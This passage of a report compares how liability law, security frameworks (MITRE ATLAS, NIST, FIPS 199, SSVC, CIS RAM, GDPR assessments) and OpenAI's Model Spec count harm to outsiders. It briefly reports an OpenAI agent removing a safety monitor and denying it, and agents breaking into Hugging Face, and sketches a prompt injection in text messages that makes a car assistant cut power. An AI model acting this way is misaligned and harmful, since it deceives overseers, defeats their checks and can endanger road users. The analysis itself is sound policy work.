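The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a precaution costs $2,500 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 4%. It prevents $6,000 of expected harm, so the firm ought to take it. If the firm has only $30,000 and must pay for every accident, the precaution saves it 6% of $30,000, or $1,800, so it won't take the precaution. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the firm from liability, which saves it 10% of $30,000, or $3,000. That is more than the precaution costs, so the firm will take it.

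Firms with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the firm with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of its premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory. This works well if insurers can see how careful each firm is and set premiums to match. If they can't, Shavell finds that compulsory insurance may make firms less careful, because they no longer have even their own assets at risk. Insurers can check whether a hotel has sprinklers, but it is probably harder for them to tell how thoroughly a company has tested its chatbot. Shavell's other remedies include minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies and direct safety regulation. These could matter a lot for AI, because a two-person start-up can deploy the same model as a large bank.

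### The Air Canada chatbot

In at least one well-known case, a chatbot user's loss did become a cost to the deployer. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The bot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But the airline's policy, on a page the bot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduced rate within a week, and spent the next few months emailing the airline without getting the refund.

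The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

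For this one passenger, the pass-through share was about 1, leaving aside 15 months of trouble. Bad publicity may well have cost Air Canada more than the award did, and in principle it can push the share above 1.

But Moffatt had several advantages that most victims lack. Airline employees had revealed the mistake, a screenshot proved what the bot had written, and Moffatt could use the tribunal cheaply, without a lawyer. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but it didn't submit the relevant part of the contract, so the tribunal never had to decide whether those terms would have protected it. It isn't known how many other passengers believed the same answer. If 20 passengers, including Moffatt, had equal losses and only Moffatt claimed, Air Canada would have borne about 5% of the total loss from the flaw, ignoring any cost from publicity.

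### How close liability law brings the share to 1

The best defence of derivative counting is that good liability law makes it harmless. If r is 1, then D + rH equals D + H, and an organization that looks only at its own costs will rank flaws A and B correctly. Shavell (2005) describes the ideal case, in which people who must pay for any harm they do, and have the assets to cover it, take the right amount of care and avoid activities that aren't worth the risk. Managers don't have to care about strangers or put a price on their suffering, because the courts set the price. Under a negligence rule, the incentive can work even if a careful firm pays nothing, as long as the firm would have had to pay had it left the flaw unfixed. On this view, if the company fixes A before B, the remedy is to improve the law rather than the company's risk method.

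This argument is good in theory, but its practical value depends on how much of the harm the law makes the organization pay for. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is a useful test because it is new and explicitly covers AI. It will apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Victims of a defective product don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Software counts as a product, even when people use it over the internet, and a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer.

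Several provisions of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) address the reasons for a low pass-through share. Companies can't use contracts to exclude or limit their liability to victims, and national laws can't cap it. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that its product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. If a hacker exploits a vulnerability that made the product defective, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation.

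The directive does less about firms that can't pay. It lets countries use compensation schemes for the victims of insolvent companies, but these schemes give a firm that expects to go bankrupt no extra reason to be careful unless it has to contribute in proportion to its risk.

The larger limitation is that only some kinds of damage count. People can claim for death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and for the destruction of personal data such as family photos. But "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" are not enough by themselves. Pure economic loss means losing money without any injury or damaged property, as Moffatt did, and as happens to a claimant who believes a wrong answer about benefits. The following table applies these rules to several cases as if they had all happened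 in the EU.

| Case | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a family's only copies of their photos | Covered if a defect caused it |
| A support bot's bad advice floods a kitchen | The damage is of a covered type, but the advice may not count as a product |
| A bot leaks the address of a woman in hiding | The leak alone is not covered, though an injury that followed from it might be |
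| An airline's bot misleads a passenger about fares | Not covered |
| A benefits bot turns away an eligible claimant | Not covered |

Courts could reasonably decide the flooded kitchen case either way. The directive excludes information, such as e-books and media files, and a chatbot's answer is information. But the answer is also the output of running software, and the directive holds manufacturers responsible when a product designed to develop unexpected behaviour causes harm.

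Other laws fill some of the gaps. Victims of a leak can still seek compensation under data protection law, and national contract or negligence law may help people who have lost money, as Canadian negligence law helped Moffatt. But those victims don't get the directive's help with proof or its ban on contractual exclusions. American public bodies can end up paying for almost none of the harm they cause, even when the victim can prove everything, as happened with the former Navy employee who lost six months of benefits.

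The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 about whether to bring such rules back. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, thinks the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Testing has become a pressing issue because OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The product liability rules would do little to help a victim like Hugging Face, because they let only individuals, not companies, claim for their own losses and cover only products already on the market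 or in service.

The share of a harm that the organization ends up paying for therefore varies a great deal with the kind of harm and the kind of victim. A European company might expect to pay for nearly all of the harm from a broken wrist, but for very little of the money a thousand pensioners lose by following its bot's bad advice. If the company counts these harms only by what they cost it, it could sensibly fix the flaw behind the broken wrist first, even if the pensioners' losses were far larger.

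## Security frameworks that count outsiders directly

Some security frameworks go beyond derivative counting and name users, bystanders or the public as people who can be harmed in their own right. But a framework can name them without giving them any influence on the result.

One way to test whether a framework counts harm to outsiders is to increase that harm while keeping the organization's loss the same. Suppose a hospital's software has two flaws that would each cost the hospital $10,000. One delays invoices, and the other could give patients the wrong dose of a drug. A framework that lists harm to patients also counts it only if it gives the dosing flaw a higher score or requires stronger protection against it.

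### External Harms in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has an entry called External Harms (AML.T0048), which covers attackers who use their access to a system to cause harm outside it. The entry lists the organization, "its users" and "the general public" as possible victims, so the catalogue covers more than losses to the system's owner.

The entry has several subdivisions. MITRE's *User Harm* covers harm at the level of individual victims "rather than at the organization level". MITRE's *Societal Harm* covers harm to the general public or vulnerable groups, such as children who see vulgar content. MITRE's *Reputational Harm* covers loss of trust in organizations, for example after a scandal or an impersonation. PromptRiskDB's *Financial Harm*, an outside copy of the definition, defines financial harm as losing money or property to theft, fraud,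 forgery or extortion. Anyone could suffer it. Another subdivision, theft of AI intellectual property, harms the owner.

Suppose hackers made the benefits office's bot ask claimants for their bank details and then emptied their accounts. ATLAS has a name and an ID number for this kind of harm, which the office's security team can use when it writes up the attack or plans a test. But ATLAS doesn't rate severity, so the team can't use it to rank the attack higher because of the claimants' losses.

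External Harms isn't linked to any particular defence either. MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive methods, links attacks to the files, logins and other items a defender can watch, but it has no such links for External Harms. PromptRiskDB's *External Harms* lists no mitigations for the entry. A reasonable explanation is that the harm comes at the end of an attack and defenders try to stop the earlier steps, though those steps are the same whether the victim is a bank or a child.

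The entry also requires an attacker. The antisemitic image searches would fit if the alleged hate campaign was real, but a claimant's $4,000 loss from an ordinary mistake by the bot would not.

Version 5.4.0 of ATLAS came out in February 2026, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *MITRE ATLAS*, and MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and several banks, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It describes AI agents as a source of new risks to "an organization's threat landscape". ATLAS may have room for outsiders, but most of the people who expand it work for organizations that want to protect themselves.

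### NIST's voluntary guidance on AI

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework has one of the broadest lists of who and what can be harmed of any risk framework. It divides harms into harm to people, harm to organizations and harm to ecosystems. Harm to people includes injury, lost economic opportunity, discrimination against a group and damage to democratic participation. Harm to an organization includes security breaches, lost money and a damaged reputation. Ecosystems include the natural environment and connected systems such as supply chains and global finance.

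The framework's 2024 Generative AI Profile applies it to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile describes 12 risks, only one of which is information security. Another is confabulation, where a model confidently states something false, so the profile clearly covers the bot's wrong answers about eligibility. Other risks include hateful content, harmful bias and help with making weapons.

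Neither document assigns a score to these harms. Organizations are supposed to estimate the likelihood and size of each impact and address the most important risks first, but they set their own risk tolerance. A company could follow the process, record that its bot misleads 100 people a year, and decide that is acceptable. The framework recommends safely halting a system's development and deployment when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. That recommendation covers harm to outsiders, but it is voluntary, like the rest of the framework.

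NIST is revising the framework under the US government's AI Action Plan, so it may soon change. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last updated in September 2026, still lists the framework. NIST now writes "super intelligence" on many pages where it used to write "artificial intelligence".

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It excludes anything beyond cybersecurity, but one of its desired outcomes is that an organization understands which of its services outsiders depend on. For AI, it advises telling users about a system's limitations and what to do when the system makes a mistake. For protecting AI systems, the draft gives this outcome the highest of three priority levels. It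 gives the lowest to managing legal requirements, including privacy and civil liberties obligations, although Megas and colleagues stress that the lowest level doesn't mean low priority.

NIST may drop those levels. It received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and its *Discussion Essay* (2026) gives removing the levels as NIST's preferred option, partly because a hospital, a shop and a power company have different priorities. This is sensible for such a broad document, but it would remove the only part of the profile that ranks some outcomes above others. In November 2026, the project's renamed web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST also planned to finish related guidance on security controls for AI by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

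Another recent NIST document, the draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), is meant to help organizations manage technology risks in light of their "broader mission and business objectives". A benefits office could easily count wrong answers among these risks, because its mission is to pay eligible people, but a maker of washing machines would have to show that flooded kitchens affect its business. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report that deals with malfunctions and misuse as well as cyberattacks. That widens the range of causes NIST's security staff consider, though an organization could still record only its own losses from each one.

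### Impact levels for government systems

FIPS 199 is a NIST standard, in force since 2004, that US federal agencies must use to decide how much protection each of their systems needs. As Radack (2004) explains in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization*, the agency takes each type of information and separately rates the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. The harm can be to individuals or to the agency's operations or assets.

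Harm to individuals is rated low if it is minor, moderate if it is significant, and high if it involves death or life-threatening injury. NIST's glossary entry *potential impact* links the parties that could be harmed with "or", so severe harm to individuals is enough for a high rating even if the agency itself is barely affected.

OWASP's method gives a low rating to the leak of the address of the woman in hiding. If a federal agency held her file, her address would rate high for confidentiality because a leak could get her killed. A system gets the highest rating of any information in it, so the whole system would also rate high for confidentiality. The agency would then start from a stricter set of security controls, such as tighter rules on who can open files.

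The harm to her therefore changes what the agency has to do. But someone has to realize that some claimants are in hiding, because a category like "contact details" sounds harmless. The levels are also coarse, since one possible death and a thousand possible deaths both rate high. The rating applies to a whole system, so it doesn't help a team choose between two flaws in it.

SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessments, adds "other organizations, or the Nation" to the list of those who can be harmed. The same wording appears in *Selecting security control baselines*, a chapter of NIST's catalogue of security controls. SP 800-30 also lets an assessor rank individual threats by rating the likelihood and impact of each on five-step scales and combining the ratings into a risk level. If attackers could use the benefits office's payment system to get into a bank, the damage to the bank would raise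 the impact rating even if the office lost nothing.

Organizations that adopt these standards by choice can rewrite the scales. Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* says the original levels do not "scale well to a University environment" and substitutes its own. Its definition of low impact still mentions individuals, but its example is the loss of a server that has a backup or isn't in production. Staff who go by the example will probably think about servers rather than individuals.

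An agency could carefully rate all its systems under FIPS 199 and never consider a claimant who gets a wrong answer from its chatbot, because the chatbot can be wrong without any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### Road users and public well-being

Carmakers use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity that assesses risk partly by the harm an attack could do to road users, including drivers, passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. An engineer rates how a possible attack would affect their safety, finances and privacy, and the working of the vehicle. Each rating is negligible, moderate, major or severe. The engineer then combines the impact with the feasibility of the attack to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

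Suppose a car's AI assistant reads incoming text messages aloud and can also control parts of the car. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant cut the power on a motorway. The safety impact is severe because people could die. A different attack lets a competitor copy the assistant's software, which could cost the manufacturer millions but has negligible consequences for road users. The standard allows the manufacturer to add a category for its own losses, provided it documents the category, but doesn't require one. OWASP's method has the opposite default, so a company has to add harm to outsiders itself.

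The manufacturer must then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or keep each risk. The EU, Japan and other places apply a United Nations regulation that makes managing cybersecurity risk a condition for selling new models. Manufacturers usually show compliance by following ISO/SAE 21434.

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method for deciding how quickly to fix a software flaw. CERT/CC developed it with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It uses a decision tree instead of a score out of 10. In CISA's version, an analyst answers questions about whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control the flaw gives them, and how an attack would affect the organization's mission and public well-being.

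Public well-being covers physical, psychological, financial and environmental harm. An effect is "material" if, for example, it injures the system's users, and "irreversible" if it is likely to kill several people. The following table uses invented flaws in a university's AI systems. In each case, attackers are already exploiting the flaw but can't automate the attack. The attack gives them full control of a system that matters little to the university's mission.

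| What attackers can do | Public well-being | CISA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Change the menu in a canteen chatbot | Minimal | Track: fix it on the normal schedule |
| Make a sports clinic's bot recommend exercises that injure people | Material | Attend: involve supervisors and fix it sooner |
| Make a laboratory's ventilation system release toxic gas | Irreversible | Act: involve senior leaders and fix it as soon as possible |

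Only the answer about the public changes from row to row, and the decision changes each time, so SSVC passes the test of holding the organization's loss fixed. Its thresholds are high, though. Financial harm counts as material only when it is likely to bankrupt several people, so a flaw that took $4,000 from each of 100 claimants might still be rated minimal. SSVC is also for flaws that attackers can exploit, so it wouldn't help an office decide how urgently to correct ordinary wrong answers.

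### A chatbot flaw in CIS RAM

The Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, publishes CIS RAM, a method that puts harm to others on the same scale as harm to the organization. It applies the Duty of Care Risk Analysis standard (DoCRA), which requires an organization to consider everyone a risk might hurt. In the fuller versions of CIS RAM, the organization defines five levels of impact on its mission, its operations, its finances and its obligations to protect others.

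The benefits office might write the following definitions, leaving out operations for brevity:

| Level | Mission: paying eligible people | The office's finances | Obligations: protecting claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No noticeable effect | Within the normal budget | No real harm |
| 2. Acceptable | A few short delays | A small overspend | Inconvenience that people can easily put right |
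| 3. Unacceptable | Some people get paid weeks late | Cuts to other work | A few people lose money or privacy but can recover |
| 4. High | Many people go unpaid | Emergency funding | Many people suffer such losses, or someone suffers a serious injury |
| 5. Catastrophic | The office can't pay benefits | The office can't keep operating | Someone could die |

Entries in the same row are supposed to be about equally bad, so the office has to decide in advance how a claimant's injury compares with a budget shortfall. Most security methods let people avoid making that comparison.

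Take the flaw that lets someone trick the bot into opening another claimant's file, and suppose again that the only file within reach belongs to the woman in hiding. The office expects almost no effect on its mission or finances, so both get a 1. Obligations get a 5. The analyst then rates expectancy from 1 to 5, based on how common such attacks are and how well the existing safeguards would stop them. The safeguards are weak, so expectancy is 4. CIS RAM multiplies expectancy by the highest impact, which gives

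4 × 5 = 20.

Without the obligations column, the score would be 4 × 1 = 4. If the office accepts scores below 9, it fixes the flaw only because of that column.

Using the highest impact makes a large difference because OWASP's method averages its factors. Suppose the office added a fifth business factor for harm to people and gave this flaw the maximum score of 9 because it could get someone killed. The average would rise only from 1.75 to 3.2, which is barely medium, because the office wouldn't lose much money.

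CIS RAM also scores the burden of the remedy. The office could stop the bot from opening any files, but then claimants would have to telephone, and some would certainly get paid weeks late. That burden has a mission impact of 3 and an expectancy of 5, so it scores 15, which is still too high. Alternatively, a programmer could make the file server check who has logged in before releasing a file. Suppose this fits within the normal budget, so its burden is 5 × 1 = 5. If it also cuts the expectancy of a leak to 1, the remaining risk is 1 × 5 = 5. Both scores are acceptable, so the office should add the check.

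This comparison is deliberately similar to the one a court makes in a negligence case, because DoCRA is meant to help organizations show judges and regulators that their safeguards were reasonable. An organization might therefore adopt the method only to protect itself in court and still count harm to outsiders directly.

The method depends heavily on the definitions. An unscrupulous office could write that claimants' losses become unacceptable only when thousands of people go hungry, though this would be hard to defend before a judge. Analysts who use CIS RAM also start from a list of security safeguards, such as access controls and backups, so they would have to add the accuracy of the bot's answers themselves. On the scale above, wrong answers that cost 100 people $4,000 each would get a 4 for obligations, and if they happened every year, the score would be 20, as high as for the leak.

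### Data protection impact assessments

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organizations to assess harm to outsiders before using personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. In this data protection impact assessment, the organization must describe what it will do with the data, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out how it will reduce them. The harms to consider include discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and damage to reputation.

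If an Irish benefits office with a database of claim files carried out both this assessment and an ordinary security risk assessment covering the office's own losses, the two would differ a good deal.

| Event | Security risk assessment | Data protection impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker copies the files | Cost of the response, fines, bad publicity | Identity theft, and danger to anyone in hiding |
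| An attack takes the database offline for a week | Idle staff and repair costs | Claimants who can't pay their rent |
| The office trains a fraud-detection model on the files | Nothing to score, because the use is authorized | False accusations against honest claimants |
| A thief steals a laptop with a well-encrypted copy | Cost of a laptop | Little harm, provided the key is safe |

The difference is largest in the fraud-detection case. Michigan's false fraud accusations didn't involve a hacker, so a security team that looked only for intruders would have had no reason to object. An assessment of the risks to claimants should at least have included false accusations, though an office keen on the system might have underestimated how likely they were.

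If the results show that the risk would remain high despite the planned safeguards, the organization must consult the data protection authority before starting the project, regardless of expected savings. The authority can prohibit the project.

However, the organization carries out its own assessment and doesn't have to publish it. The law sets no numerical scale, so two offices can reach different conclusions about the same database. The law also covers only the use of personal data. A bot that opens claim files is clearly covered, but one that gives general advice and keeps no record of who asked might not be assessed at all, even if it misleads many people.

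### Why these frameworks count outsiders

Some of these frameworks count outsiders because the systems they cover can physically injure people. A hacked car can kill a pedestrian, and a vehicle standard that rated that death by its effect on the manufacturer's profits would not be credible. CVSS includes a Safety value for the same reason.

In other cases, the organization exists to serve the public. A federal agency can't sensibly treat citizens' deaths as outside its concern, and CISA's job includes protecting infrastructure the whole country relies on. The GDPR instead imposes a legal duty to outsiders, and CIS RAM helps an organization meet the duty of care it may already have to them under negligence law.

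NIST's documents suggest that a public-spirited publisher isn't enough to make harm to outsiders count. NIST wrote both FIPS 199 and the AI Risk Management Framework, and the AI framework covers a much wider range of possible victims. But it leaves each organization to decide how much harm to outsiders should matter, so for many companies it may serve only as a list of possible harms. Federal agencies must follow FIPS 199, and a higher rating under it brings stricter controls.

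A retailer's shopping assistant will rarely put anyone in physical danger, and the retailer has no public mandate. The retailer may have duties over personal data, but it often owes little to a customer who only loses money on bad advice. Its security team could still choose CIS RAM and adapt it to cover wrong answers, but is not required to.

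## Whose harms alignment documents and tests count

A retailer's shopping assistant usually runs on a model that another company trained, and that company may have rules about whom the model must not harm. Those rules come from alignment work, and they may protect customers and strangers better than the retailer's security method does, depending on what the developer is trying to align the model with.

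### Aligning a model with one person or with everyone

The researcher Paul Christiano uses a narrow definition called intent alignment, in which an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The person is the system's principal, meaning someone whose instructions the system should follow. A system aligned in this sense can still make mistakes. If a benefits bot tries to answer correctly but gets the rule wrong, the fault is in its competence rather than its alignment.

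Other people come into this definition only through the principal. Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to have an empty flat cleared. The last tenant left furniture worth $2,000 and plans to collect it next week. One firm charges $300 and would take everything to the dump, while another charges $500 and would put the furniture in storage. Let w be the weight the landlord gives to a dollar of the tenant's losses compared with a dollar of their own. To an agent that does what the landlord wants, the first firm effectively costs

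$300 + w × $2,000

and the second costs $500. The agent will choose storage only if w is greater than 0.1. A kind landlord's w might be close to 1. But if the landlord cares only about having to pay compensation, w is just the pass-through share, r, and the agent's sum has the same form as D + rH. An agent aligned with a selfish principal therefore counts harm to outsiders derivatively, as FAIR does.

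Value alignment aims a system at wider values, such as fairness or the welfare of everyone it affects. An agent aligned this way would count the tenant's furniture at close to its full value even if the landlord didn't care about the tenant. But people disagree about values, and someone has to choose which ones to use. The landlord could also reasonably object to paying for an agent that overrules them.

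In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues try to include everyone's interests by describing alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned if it unduly favours one party over another. For example, an assistant that writes thousands of fake restaurant reviews favours its user over society, and one that keeps a lonely person chatting all night to raise revenue favours its developer over its user. An assistant can also unduly favour society over its users, as it would if it refused to help anyone plan a lawful protest because protests are disruptive.

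On this account, harm to outsiders can be a form of misalignment in itself. The hard part is deciding which harms are undue. It seems clearly unfair to destroy $2,000 worth of furniture to save $200, but it is less clear what the agent should do if the furniture is worth $250 and the tenant has ignored three letters about it.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that following someone's intentions isn't enough, because an AI system's behaviour also has to be justifiable to the other people it affects, who may hold quite different moral beliefs. They think the right principles for a system are the ones a fair process would produce. On this view, the tenant has a claim on how the landlord's agent behaves even though he has never typed anything to it.

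This is attractive in theory, but nobody has run such a process with everyone a popular chatbot affects. Developers do collect opinions. OpenAI, for example, is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in its latest rules for its models, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI still makes the final decision about those rules.

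### Authority and standing in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec deals with its models' everyday behaviour, while a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, covers the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly face situations their instructions don't address, so they need to understand human intentions and values. The new version has five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes:

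- Faithfulness to human intent means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Minimizing harm means respecting firm safety limits and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.
- Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- Facilitating human agency means helping people to think things through and make their own decisions.
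- Care means considering the situation of "those affected", respecting the norms of society and of the relevant profession, and producing dependable work.

OpenAI calls the first value the foundation, so the document starts from something close to intent alignment. The second and fifth values also cover people who haven't given the model instructions.

A party has authority if the model should follow its instructions, and standing if the model should take harm to it into account. A taxi passenger has both, because the driver should go where she asks and shouldn't injure her. A pedestrian has only standing, because he can't tell the driver where to go, but the driver still mustn't run him over.

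OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) sets out each party's authority in detail. It uses "developer" for a customer who builds a product on OpenAI's models, whom this report calls a deployer. The table below gives each party's authority and the basis of its standing.

| Party | Authority | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Highest, since it writes the hard rules | A stated goal is to protect it from legal and reputational harm |
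| Deployer | Below OpenAI | Presumably among the "others" whom models mustn't seriously harm |
| User | Below the deployer | Named as someone whom models mustn't seriously harm |
| Third party | None | Among the "others" |

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found this order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

Third parties have no authority over the model, partly for security reasons. By default, the model should not obey instructions in quoted text, web pages or tool outputs. Otherwise anyone could take over an agent by emailing its user. But a message that carries no authority may still contain evidence of harm. Suppose a debt collection firm's AI agent reads the firm's post and books home visits. A debtor writes to ask the firm not to come on Tuesday, because her son is having an operation that day. The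 agent shouldn't obey her, or other debtors could write in and order it to cancel their debts. But it shouldn't ignore the operation either. A sensible agent would tell the firm about the letter and ask whether it wants another day.

The protection that standing gives depends on how serious the harm is. OpenAI's hard rules, which neither deployers nor users can override, mostly forbid the model to contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command. OpenAI also has red lines against using its models for harms such as genocide, terrorism, child abuse and mass surveillance. The victims of these harms are mostly third parties, so the strongest protections in the document don't depend on what the victims can do to OpenAI. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in the new version.

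Mowshowitz also found that OpenAI now describes the purpose of its hard rules with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on not exposing private personal information or breaking the law. He thinks this is a mistake, though most of the earlier content is still there. The change might be an improvement for the woman in hiding whose address is in the benefits office's files. OWASP's method rates the leak of her address as low, but a model that followed OpenAI's rules should refuse to reveal it to her ex-husband, regardless of what the leak would cost the office.

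The Model Spec also covers harm that involves no attacker. The 2025 version has a category for execution errors, where the model interprets the task correctly but carries it out badly. Its examples include wrong medication doses and inaccurate information that damages someone's reputation. An invented fraud conviction is this kind of error, and the wrong answer that costs a claimant $4,000 is similar. Both are hard to score under the security methods that require an attacker.

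But the Model Spec has no scale for comparing these harms, such as 100 lost benefit payments and one false accusation. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from whoever has more authority, and when two of the hard rules conflict, it should default to inaction. This approach is reasonable for a document about how a model should behave in a conversation, but an office with two faults to fix can't use it to choose between them.

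The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI accepts that they don't yet fully behave this way. Constantin reports that, the week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios, Model Spec Evals, to measure how well its models comply. Because these tests check behaviour against the Model Spec, they reflect its choices about whose harm matters.

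### Side effects on people who never used the system

An agent can harm third parties while doing exactly what its user asked. Suppose someone asks an agent to get a table for four on Friday night. To be safe, it books six restaurants, and five of them turn other customers away for a table that stays empty. Neither the user nor the company that runs the agent loses anything, so a security team that counted only their losses would record no harm.

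OpenAI deals with this under side effects. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what a model should consider, including whether an action is irreversible, is out of proportion to the goal, or might come as an unpleasant surprise. The model should prefer actions it can undo, but balance these considerations against finishing the task quickly and well. In the restaurant case, it could book one table, or book two and cancel one the same afternoon.

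In the October 2026 version, OpenAI expanded its guidance on side effects but lowered its authority from a hard rule to a default that a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports an assessment generated by Anthropic's model Opus that it made no practical difference because of what users could already do.

The lower level makes sense for side effects on the user. If a woman tells an agent to delete everything in her downloads folder, including files she might want later, the files are hers to delete. OpenAI gives a similar example of a user who asks the model to roast them. The model should generally agree, despite its default against abuse, because the user has asked to be mocked.

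The argument is much weaker when the side effects fall on someone else. The restaurants didn't agree to the six bookings, and the user can't agree on their behalf. OpenAI's hard rules would still stop a user from waiving a serious danger to others, and the values of care and minimizing harm still apply. But leaving a table empty on a Friday night is unlikely to break a hard rule. Third parties are therefore least protected against moderate harms, such as a few hundred dollars of lost business.

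A related rule, which remains at the highest level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This protects outsiders from an agent that wrongly guesses it is in a test and emails real people. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects matter at least as much.

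### Harms the model shouldn't police

OpenAI doesn't want its models to enforce morality. In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society.

One of its examples is a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan and mention that the industry is heavily regulated. OpenAI treats it as a violation if the model insists on discussing the ethics first. Yet a successful tobacco company would probably kill some of its customers, so the model is expected to help cause a fairly large harm to outsiders. This presumably differs from helping to make a bomb because selling tobacco is legal, adult smokers have some choice, and the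 plan is many steps away from any death.

Possible harm to third parties therefore limits what the model itself may do, but the model has no general mission to protect them. Suppose an agent is doing a factory's accounts and finds invoices suggesting that the factory dumps solvents in a river. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent should refuse to help hide the dumping and could tell the person it works for what it found, but it shouldn't secretly email the police.

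There are good reasons for this restraint. A model often sees only a small part of the situation. The factory may already have reported the dumping, or a rival may have planted the invoices to get the factory raided. A model used by millions of people would also repeat the same misjudgement many times. But people downstream may be drinking the water, and the only user who knows about the solvents may be the one who ordered the dumping. A human accountant in the model's position might well have a duty to report it. The argument for restraint seems stronger while models are easy to fool and their judgement is uneven, but it will weaken if they become more reliable than the people they work for.

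The five values don't remove this tension. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules for action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. He also notes that OpenAI cut back its old section on loving humanity, which the company had classed as a matter of style. That section may have been one of the few parts of the document that encouraged the model to care about outsiders for their own sake.

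### OpenAI's own losses

The 2025 Model Spec opens with three goals. The first is to deploy models that empower deployers and users, the second is to prevent serious harm to "users or others", and the third is to maintain the company's licence to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. The third goal overlaps with OWASP's worksheet, which scores reputation damage and non-compliance.

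A company's wish to stay in business is legitimate and can benefit outsiders. If a model defames someone, OpenAI may face a lawsuit, so the company and the victim both have reason to want the model to be careful. But the interests of the company and outsiders can also conflict. If a journalist asks the model to help investigate whether OpenAI mistreated its contractors, the answer might help the contractors but harm OpenAI's reputation.

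OpenAI limits the goal's influence in two ways. The three goals are not direct instructions to the model, though they can help when the rules are ambiguous. OpenAI also promises to optimize the model's answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue. The journalist should therefore get honest help if the model does what OpenAI intends.

In March 2026, OpenAI shortened its description of the third goal to maintaining its licence to operate, without mentioning lawsuits or reputation. None of the five values introduced that October is about protecting the company. But values differ from company goals, so OpenAI may still have the third goal.

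### Animals, future people and AI systems

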